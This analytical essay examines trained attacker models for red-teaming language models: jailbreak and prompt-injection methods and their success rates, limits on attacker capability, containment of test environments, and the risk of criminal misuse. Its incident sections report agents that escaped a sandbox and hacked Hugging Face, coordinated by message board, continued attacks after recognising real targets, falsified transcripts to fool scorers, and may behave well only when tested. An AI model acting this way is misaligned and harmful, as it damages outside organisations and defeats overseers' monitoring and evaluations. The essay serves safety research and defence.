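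Training can overcome some of this, since small trained attackers have beaten much larger targets. But Slingshot, a 7-billion-parameter attacker that did so, relied on essentially one approach, so its success doesn't show that a small attacker can find many kinds of failure.

Anyone who has a small attacker's parameters can retrain it for other purposes, but it will still be a small model, so they would gain little that they couldn't get from a free model of the same size.

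A developer could go further and train a small model on nothing but attacks. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows why this might fail. The researchers trained networks on an artificial task, deciding whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a string is odd or even. None of 40 networks learned this task when trained on it alone, even after two billion examples. The 16 positions were divided into four groups of four, and 27 of 40 networks learned the full task when training also included each group as a separate, easier task.

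Writing a convincing fake invoice could depend on broader knowledge in the same way, because the attacker has to know how businesses write to each other. But Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that some narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Another possibility is to prune a large model, deleting the parts that attacking doesn't need. In the same paper's small networks, the parts responsible for different skills often overlapped. After the team pruned a network as far as they could while keeping one skill, a little extra training often partly restored another. A pruned attacker could therefore pass a test for leftover skills and still regain the deleted ones quickly. Pruning worked better after training that pushed whole groups of unneeded connections towards zero.

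#### Add-on modules for single styles

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, divided the work of attacking among ten modules. Each module is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, to write jailbreaks in one style, such as slang, role play or false authority. A separate selector picks the module for each attempt. One version of the selector gives each style a score of

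average success + √2 · √(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of attempts so far and n is the number made in that style. After 100 attempts, a style that has worked 20 times out of 50 scores about 0.83. A style that has worked once out of five scores about 1.56, so the selector tries it next, because its poor record could still be bad luck.

With this selector, the attacker succeeded against GPT-4o on 30% of requests at the first attempt and on 93% within ten attempts. These figures are generous, because the team counted any reply as a success unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals.

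The more informative test was against Llama 3.1 8B, again counting only the first attempt:

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instructed to use a randomly chosen style | 38.5% |
| With a selector but no trained modules | 50.9% |
| With trained modules but no selector | 55.8% |
| With both | 58.7% |

Mistral-7B on its own achieved about two-thirds of the full system's success rate. The added modules don't restrict it, and removing them leaves an ordinary general-purpose model. The design is narrow only in the attacks it has been trained on, and anyone who wants a new style can train another module on a single chip.

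This design misses some weaknesses. Each new style needs its own training run, and the system can't combine two styles in one attempt; Ziakas and colleagues leave combining them for future work. But the selector's choices show where a target is weak. A greedier version of the selector used hypothetical scenarios in 76% of its attempts against Llama 3.1 8B and slang in 46% against GPT-4o.

#### Choosing from a fixed list

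A stricter design would keep the selector but replace the modules with a list of finished attacks. The attacker would then consist of a few averages and counts. It couldn't write anything, however much it was trained, unless somebody changed the list. This is the closest a language attacker can come to the Go attackers.

A fixed list of attacks would also miss anything new. When OpenAI replayed saved human attacks against GPT-5.6, they missed weaknesses that new attacks found. A fixed list is useful for checking that old failures haven't come back. A list of general strategies would find more, but something has to turn each strategy into text that suits the target, and the obvious candidate is another language model.

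#### A fixed slot and a fixed budget

A fixed slot for each attack, like GPT-Red's, limits the attacker's actions but not its knowledge. It also rules out attacks that need changes in several places, such as a fraudulent email that looks genuine because a planted calendar entry confirms it.

The harness enforces the slot from outside the model, so training can't remove it. But the limit disappears when someone runs the same model in a different harness. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to be a "drop-in" red-teamer that worked in unfamiliar harnesses and could, for example, write malicious Slack messages without having trained on any.

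A limit on queries has the same strengths and weaknesses, and it hinders an attacker most when the target is robust. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for indirect injections is 0.21%, so an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. An attacker limited to 50 attempts would usually find no successful injection.

#### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted relearning the material,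 even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that ignorance can be much easier to undo. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They then trained another model, adding an update after every fiftieth step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the text it had originally trained on.

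The two results aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about hazardous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical writing. Medicine also overlaps with the ordinary biology that stayed in the training data. Even so, the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* shouldn't be taken as typical.

Filtering would suit some attackers better than others. Writing prompt injections doesn't require knowledge of how viruses spread, so removing that knowledge from a model built for the task should barely affect its performance. But the task does require knowledge of software, business correspondence and deception, which are the subjects that would make the model dangerous. Filtering out biology would be harder for an attacker that tests whether a chatbot will help with biological weapons, because it might need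 some biology to steer a technical conversation.

Filtering also has to happen before the main training begins, so OpenAI couldn't have applied it to GPT-5.5 when it built GPT-Red. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its input, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with such information. An attacker with a search tool could look up what it lacks, so removing knowledge does little unless the developer also restricts what the attacker can do.

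### Why useful attackers tend to be general

Each of these limits makes an attacker either less useful or only superficially narrow, because an attack on a capable agent has to fit in with whatever the agent is doing. An injection in a financial report has to read like part of the report, and a fake error message has to make sense to a model that can program. Since the agent can work on almost any subject, an attacker meant to find unexpected failures needs some knowledge of almost every subject too.

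The results from Panfilov and colleagues support this. They also found that models with higher scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to attack more successfully. This suggests that understanding people, or at least what people have written about each other, helps a model attack. But this is only a correlation, and models that do well in social science tend to do well in other subjects too.

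OpenAI chose generality deliberately. Wallace and colleagues wanted one attacker with a wide range of methods so that they wouldn't need many specialised ones.

The best counterexample comes from Go, where an attacker that loses to amateurs beat a program that no human could match in normal play. The attacker made up for its lack of knowledge with practice, using 2,223 days of computing on one type of chip. Practice was relatively easy to arrange because the rules determine who has won and each move has at most 361 possible points. Practising on a coding agent is slower, and a judge may misread the result. So an attacker that knows little can still find serious failures, but it probably needs a lot of practice and a task that a program can score reliably. With few queries as well as little knowledge, an attacker is unlikely to find many failures in a strong target.

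### The case for many specialists

The best argument for narrow attackers relies on using many of them, so no single one has to find everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that developers could get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of services instead of a single general agent. Each service would have a bounded task and limited resources and time. Michaud and colleagues likewise mention that an ecosystem of narrow tools might reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

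Red-teaming could use several small models, such as one that writes fake error messages, another that alters images, and a third that builds up an attack over several messages. Each would have a fixed slot and a fixed number of queries, and a simple program would start it and shut it down. Someone who stole one of these models would get only that model's skill.

Specialists might also find failures that a single attacker misses because of mode collapse. If a developer assigns each specialist a different method, they can't all settle on the same one. Many of the failures a developer has to fix are of familiar types, and finding them may not require broad knowledge.

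How well this works depends on overlap. Suppose each of ten specialists finds a tenth of a target's failures. If they all find the same ones, the group finds 10%. If their findings are independent, it finds

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. If no two specialists find the same failure, the group finds everything.

The Go experiments give some evidence that attacks overlap even when they don't come from the same attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained several attackers from different starting points. One found the gift attack, but most of the reliable attacks were variations on the cyclic one. Assigning each attacker a different method might have produced more variety.

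The more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which specialists to build, and a failure outside the chosen types will stay hidden however good the specialists are. A developer could ask a general model to suggest new types and then train specialists for them. That would restrict the general model to a short planning task, but it would bring back some of the generality that the specialists were meant to avoid. Specialists could probably cover many known types of failure at lower risk, but the case for relying on them to find unknown ones is much weaker.

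### How to compare them at equal cost

A fair experiment would give one general attacker and a group of specialists the same total computing power for training and testing, the same number of queries and the same access to the target. It should also include a group of specialists built from the same starting model as the general attacker. Otherwise, the general attacker might win because of its size rather than its breadth.

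It is hard to decide whether to count the cost of the starting model. A company that has already built a frontier model can turn it into an attacker without paying for it again, but an outside tester would have to pay for a starting model. The researchers should therefore report results both with and without that cost.

The target should be a capable agent into which a separate team has built a range of weaknesses, only some of them of types that the specialists' designers know about. Because the number of planted weaknesses is known, the researchers could calculate what share of them each side missed. People should check the successful attacks and group them by cause, so that a thousand versions of one attack count as one finding. The researchers could also harden a separate copy of the target against each side's attacks and then test each copy with the other side's, as Yun and colleagues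 did with their two methods.

The experiment should also measure how little else each attacker can do. Researchers could give each attacker, and each group of specialists working together, the same tests of hacking and persuasion before and after a fixed amount of further training. If a group of specialists found nearly as many unfamiliar weaknesses as the general attacker, and stayed poor at hacking even after the further training, developers would have a strong reason to give up the general attacker. If the specialists found only the familiar weaknesses, developers would still need a general attacker to find the rest.

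## Can a capable attacker be kept inside its test environment?

An attacker general enough to find unfamiliar failures could also do damage outside the test. To keep a released model from causing harm, developers normally train it to refuse dangerous requests, give it standing instructions about what is allowed, and run classifiers, separate models that block suspicious inputs and outputs. Testers have to do without some of these protections when they test offensive ability, because they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6-Cyber and trained the model to refuse less.

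The remaining safeguards are containment, meaning technical limits on what the model can reach, and the model's own tendency to stay within the limits of its task. Either can prevent harm if the other fails, but several tests in the summer of 2026 had neither.

Developers who remove a model's outer layers to measure its skill may also make it much more likely to break the rules. After the Hugging Face incident described below, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computers outside its task. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products instead of the lighter ones OpenAI uses in research.

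### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during evaluations of their hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model, which was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol played a smaller part. No published account links GPT-Red to these evaluations.

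The test was ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. An agent succeeds by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data meant to prove that its exploit worked. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. There were 198 that had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service. They then used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

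Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the finer details may be wrong.

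OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had already found a way to produce the flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. The scorer made no such check, so the days they spent attacking another company did not raise their score. The incident suggests that a capable attacker with the right tools might exploit a flawed judge and also attack the computers behind it.

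The agents did not consistently respect the limits of their task. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway. One held back because nobody had authorised it to harm real systems, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". Others refused and left the message board. They were right to refuse, but this didn't protect Hugging Face because hundreds of other agents kept going.

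#### How long it took to notice

The agents got online on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover their activity came 11 days later, on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

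OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

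So the slow detection was only partly a technical failure. Several people saw parts of the problem, but those who could have stopped the tests didn't understand what those parts meant, and a more sensitive alarm alone would not have fixed that.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its parameters. It now runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it has removed the shared service from that part of its research systems. It monitors the private reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

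OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But an incident that investigators have already analyzed is easier to catch than a new one.

OpenAI is also changing its training, because the research model seems to have learned some of these habits there. During one of the training runs that produced it, the model probed the surrounding systems more often as the run went on, and some of these attempts earned rewards. The company now wants its graders to reward a model for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

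These incidents led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports a second pause in late September, after more incidents with agents. Training resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet.

### Tests that were left open

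Other companies soon disclosed intrusions of their own, but most didn't involve a breakout. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment.

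Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a company that runs this many tests will see events that rare. They are also easy to miss. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and it continued the attack each time.
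- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

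Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service (statement quoted in Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*). US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards, and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

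The day before, OpenAI (2026) had reported that one of its models also broke into a real website during a test at Irregular. As in one of Anthropic's cases, the website happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular ran the tests for all three companies, so these cases are weak evidence about how careful each company is, but they show that one supplier's mistake can affect several companies.

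Three incidents involving a Google model became public in September. According to press reports quoted by Willison, the model entered protected systems once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model stopped each time it determined it had accessed a real company's systems. Google had known about the incidents since July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Its reason for not disclosing them earlier was that they had caused no harm. It is unclear from these reports whether the model broke out of its test environment or somebody had left the environment open.

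#### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21% of that model's runs, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

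In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

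AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and no agent attacked its internal systems. The sandbox worked, but it had a large gap by design. The institute now says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### A test of whether models stay in scope

OpenAI later turned the Hugging Face incident into a test called the ExploitGym honeypot. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-6 Cyber's 99.93% score for staying in scope comes from this test. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 94.49%, and both models ran without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in its products. The rate of violations therefore fell by a factor of nearly 80.

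This is a big improvement, but violations are still likely over enough runs. If runs are independent, GPT-5.6 Cyber would have an even chance of at least one violation after about 12 runs, and GPT-6 Cyber after about 990. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. At a rate of 0.07%, 20,000 runs would produce about 14 violations. The runs might not be independent, since an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

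The results also vary a lot between models of the same generation. OpenAI reported a rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Cyber was built on Sol, so its much lower rate of 5.51% is surprising. Its extra training might explain the gap, or the two tests might have been run under different conditions.

#### Models that recognise the test

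A model that can tell when somebody is checking its restraint might behave well only then. Suppose it recognises the test in a share q of runs and never breaks the rules in those runs. If it breaks them at a rate r in the others, the measured rate is

(1 − q) · r

With a measured rate of 0.07%, r would be 0.7% if the model recognised 90% of the tests. If it recognised 99%, r would be 7%, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber's measured rate. Both values of q, 90% and 99%, are invented, and nobody has published the real value for GPT-6 Cyber.

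There are reasons to think the risk of escape isn't zero. The honeypot resembles the famous Hugging Face incident, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) says that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation built to mimic that incident. The model might have learned to stay in scope generally, or only what to do in this kind of scenario. According to The Insider, OpenAI still worries that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so it tries to make its tests more realistic. OpenAI also added a note to Astra's system card in September saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

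A model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may also be more reckless than it would be in the real world. Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it had concluded that nothing around it was real. A model that thinks somebody is testing its honesty may instead be more careful. A scope test could therefore overstate or understate how often a model goes out of scope, but with a result as low as 0.07%, understatement is the greater concern.

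Reading the model's private reasoning would help settle the matter, but that reasoning may be becoming less informative. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could also do badly on a test without being caught by monitors when OpenAI told it to, though this doesn't show that it would try to on its own.

### Attackers that only write text

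The models in these incidents could run programs, but most attackers described in the research literature can't. Slingshot, for example, can only send messages to a simulated agent, so nothing it writes can open a network connection. Its developers don't have to rely on its behavior to keep it contained, so the summer's intrusions are very weak evidence of how dangerous it is to run.

However, this holds only if the target is harmless as well. If the target is an agent with a working email account or web browser, a successful attack lets the attacker do things through the target that it couldn't do alone. The developer therefore has to contain the whole test setup, including the target. For example, a test in which the goal is to leak data to an outside address needs a fake address and fake data, or a network that blocks the message.

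An attacker whose output goes into shared storage might also influence agents that have nothing to do with its test. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's message was enough to overcome another's scruples, which is essentially a prompt injection between agents. Mythos 5 likewise left instructions in public places, reasoning that other AI systems might follow them.

The monitor also reads the attacker's output, and it is often a language model itself. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to fool the automated scorer by altering their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. A model trained for months to mislead other language models might be better at this than a model trained to hack software. Nobody seems to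 have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to contain an attacker with limits that don't depend on another model's judgement.

An attacker with a terminal is much like the cyber models. GPT-Red has one, and its starting model could already hack. GPT-Red doesn't need to break into anything to do its job, so it may have less reason to probe its surroundings than an agent stuck on ExploitGym. But a very robust target could also make GPT-Red's task nearly impossible, and it might then look for a way to fool the scorer, as the agents in July did.

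Even an attacker with no tools affects real customers and real money when its target is a live system, as when OpenAI aimed one at the office vending machine. The test then differs from an intrusion only in its agreed goals.

### Stronger isolation and what it costs

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow rules that it says it also follows. Hacking tests should run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. Before starting, the tester should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. A monitor should watch the run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

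The rules also cover wording. When the statement "You do not have internet access" turned out to be false, some of the Claude models took it as evidence that the internet they had found was part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" takes no more effort to write, and it applies even if somebody has left a connection open.

Another rule is that testers should confirm that each task is solvable. This would have helped with ExploitGym, but it is hard to apply to red-teaming, because a developer trains an attacker to find out whether a target can be broken and can't confirm the answer in advance. OpenAI's idea of rewarding a model for stopping safely seems more promising for red-teaming, provided the reward is too small to make the attacker give up early.

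A stricter measure is to isolate the test network physically, with no cable or wireless link to anything else. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no direct internet access, but they got out through a service that did. On a physically isolated network, that service would have had no outside connection to exploit, and a misconfigured setting couldn't have opened one. The agents could still have left each other messages and taken over machines inside the network, as they did with one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but they couldn't have reached Hugging Face.

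Isolating an attacker is harder when the models are large. A small attacker and an open-weight target fit on one disconnected machine, so there is little excuse for not isolating them. A system like GPT-Red would need the attacker, the target and the judge to all run inside the isolated network. The developer would have to set aside many expensive chips, bring in every software update by hand, and protect another copy of its most valuable models from theft. An outside tester usually reaches the model over the internet, so it couldn't use such a network unless the developer handed over the model's parameters or let the tester work on its premises.

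Isolation also makes tests less realistic, which is why AISI had allowed internet access. It now requires testers to justify that access each time, and it is building finer controls that let agents reach only some sites. These controls keep tests more realistic than a physical gap does, but a mistake in them could let an agent out.

Anthropic has also tried simulating the outside world. In one set of tests, a language model made up the result of every action the tested model took, so nothing ran. This made it safe to study a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on 80 tasks known to be open to cheating. That model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. An attacker with a simulated terminal is about as easy to contain as one that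 only writes text. But a simulator can't reliably predict how real software would respond to a new attack, and a clever model may notice inconsistencies in the simulation.

None of these measures can isolate an attacker from a live system it is supposed to attack. The safest compromise is probably to let it practise on an isolated copy, have a person read its final attack, and send only that text to the real system. The attacker then can't adapt to the real system's replies, so the test will miss some failures a persistent intruder would find.

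## What could criminals do with an attacker model, and who should have access?

Sealing off the test environment helps keep an attacker model from getting out by itself, but it does little to stop an employee from copying the model's parameters and nothing to stop a developer from publishing them. The harm from a leak would depend on what criminals can already do without the model.

### What criminals already have

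A criminal could use an attacker model to jailbreak a commercial model, for example to get an exploit it would normally refuse to write. This is only worth doing if the commercial model is better at the task than an open-weight model, which the criminal can run privately.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks, each built around a known software flaw. A model had to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept showing that it was real, and write a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a usable attack. The team treated explanations and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

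Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the team could check. So a criminal who wants an exploit for a known flaw often doesn't need to jailbreak a model. Jailbreaks matter more for work that only the best closed models can do.

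Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the victim chooses the model. A criminal who wants a company's email has to fool whichever agent reads it, and running a free model on their own computer wouldn't give them access. Since OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly for prompt injection, a leak of the model would probably help criminals more with injection than with jailbreaking.

#### A measured gain

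*DACE*, a November 2026 paper by Yu, Wen and colleagues, gives some idea of what a published attacker would add. The researchers trained an attacker and a defender together. They sorted attacks into 120 types, combining 12 kinds of harm with 10 styles, and gave the attacker a bonus for using types it had rarely used. They then ran existing search programs with either the trained attacker or the same model without attack training. The table shows the share of 320 harmful requests on which each combination succeeded. PAIR is Chao and colleagues' 2023 method, and AutoDAN-Turbo is a later program that saves strategies as it goes.

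| Target and method | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, PAIR | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5, PAIR | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 10.0% | 20.9% |

The trained attacker was barely more useful than the untrained one on its own. When run inside the four search programs the team tried, it outperformed the untrained one by 4 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that training gave it better starting points for a search. A thief would therefore benefit most if they already had such a program, and several are free.

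These gains come from a single training run, and they somewhat overstate how much the trained attacker would help a real criminal. The comparison is with its untrained version, but a criminal could use a stronger open-weight model with the refusals removed. The attacker is also presumably far weaker than GPT-Red, however, so the table is of little use for estimating the harm from a GPT-Red leak.

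### Old attacks and the means to make new ones

A stolen list of attacks becomes less useful as developers train their models to resist them. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks on models GPT-Red had not trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. A thief would have to use the list quickly or look for older targets, unless they had the attacker model and could make new attacks.

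Old attacks can also start working again, because a model that learns to resist new attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues keep an archive of successful attacks and retrain the defender on those that still seem dangerous. The program estimates the danger of each attack as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s is the number of times the attack has succeeded and f is the number of times it has failed. A new entry has one success, so it starts at about 0.67. One failure lowers the estimate to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.4, below the 0.45 at which the program deletes the attack. Both counts also shrink by a tenth each round, so the program gradually stops trusting old results and tests the attack again. Without the archive, early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often against the defender as they did with it.

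A criminal could keep the same kind of records. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoAttack, in which an ordinary language model attacks using a file of saved strategies. The program retires strategies that stop working but occasionally retries them in case a target has become vulnerable. It succeeded on 93% to 97% of requests against three large models, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1 and Qwen3.5. Over 400 requests against Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per request fell from about 20 to 11 as the file grew.

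A file of attack strategies is as easy to copy as a list of prompts, but a capable model can use it to write new attacks, as an attacker model can. Developers who withhold an attacker's parameters but publish its strategies may still give criminals much of what they would want.

GPT-Red would lose value too, though more slowly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 and its successors on attacks from GPT-Red and related models, so a stolen copy would probably do worst against OpenAI's newest models. Other companies' models haven't had that training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-Red's success rates against them, but much smaller attacker models have beaten several companies' models without training on them. A thief could also train GPT-Red further on the target model. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or some general advice, so the thief wouldn't need much skill.

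### Products that stay exposed

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. For this reason, Maple and colleagues consider publishing attacks on open-weight models especially risky, and all eight models in their MLCommons benchmark are open-weight.

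Businesses can also be slow to update products built on commercial models. A business that has tested its customer-service agent on one version of a model may put off moving to the next because the agent might behave differently. If 10,000 businesses run a vulnerable version and half of those still using it upgrade every three months, 625 are still exposed after a year. That may be too few to interest a criminal who has to write each attack by hand, but an automated attacker could try them all with little effort.

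The businesses can protect themselves without waiting for a better model by limiting what the agent can do. For example, no prompt injection can make an agent send money if the agent has no way to send it. Such limits also work against attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

### What it would cost to copy GPT-Red

OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that, after more than a year of work with the company's computing resources, it was confident GPT-Red would be stronger than any copycat.

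That is probably right about an exact copy. Anyone trying to copy the model would also need a starting model as good as GPT-5.5, many realistic tasks, and various strong defenders to practise on. A criminal gang is unlikely to have all of these, though a government might.

But a criminal only needs an attacker that works on a profitable target, not one as good as GPT-Red. Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot on four chips for 39 hours, which would cost about $310 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not counting failed experiments or anyone's time. Yu and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight A100s. Yin and colleagues' attacker has only 4 billion parameters but got past several recent commercial models.

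The cost of copying therefore protects the best-defended agents much better than the rest. It doesn't protect against theft, because someone who steals GPT-Red's parameters gets the result of the year's work without paying for it. A criminal would need a server with many expensive chips to run a model of that size, but could rent one.

### Evidence of criminal use

The published work on GPT-Red and DACE mentions no case of a criminal using a trained attacker model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim of prompt injection sees at most the injected text, which doesn't reveal whether a person, an ordinary chatbot or a trained attacker model wrote it.

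Hostile groups have used ordinary models after getting round their safeguards. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. They told the model they worked for a security company and were doing defensive tests. Earlier that year, the security company Cato Networks reported that two criminal chatbots sold as versions of "WormGPT" were the ordinary models Grok and Mixtral with instructions to ignore their safeguards.

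In those cases, a simple cover story or a set of written instructions was enough, so a trained attacker model would have added little. It would help more against models that no longer fall for such tricks. As developers get better at stopping handmade attacks, criminals will have more reason to train or steal an attacker model.

### The precedent of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security professionals use to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have used it for years, often in cracked copies that run without a licence. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of it rose 161% between 2019 and 2020. In 2023, Microsoft linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

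On 31 March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for healthcare organisations, got a US court order that helped them take down servers running cracked copies. In June 2024, an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave hosting companies 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use. According to Europol, 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

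So misuse of a leaked tool can be reduced, but this took the combined efforts of a large software company, the courts and several police forces, and came more than ten years after the program first went on sale. Criminals could also switch to similar tools, some of them free.

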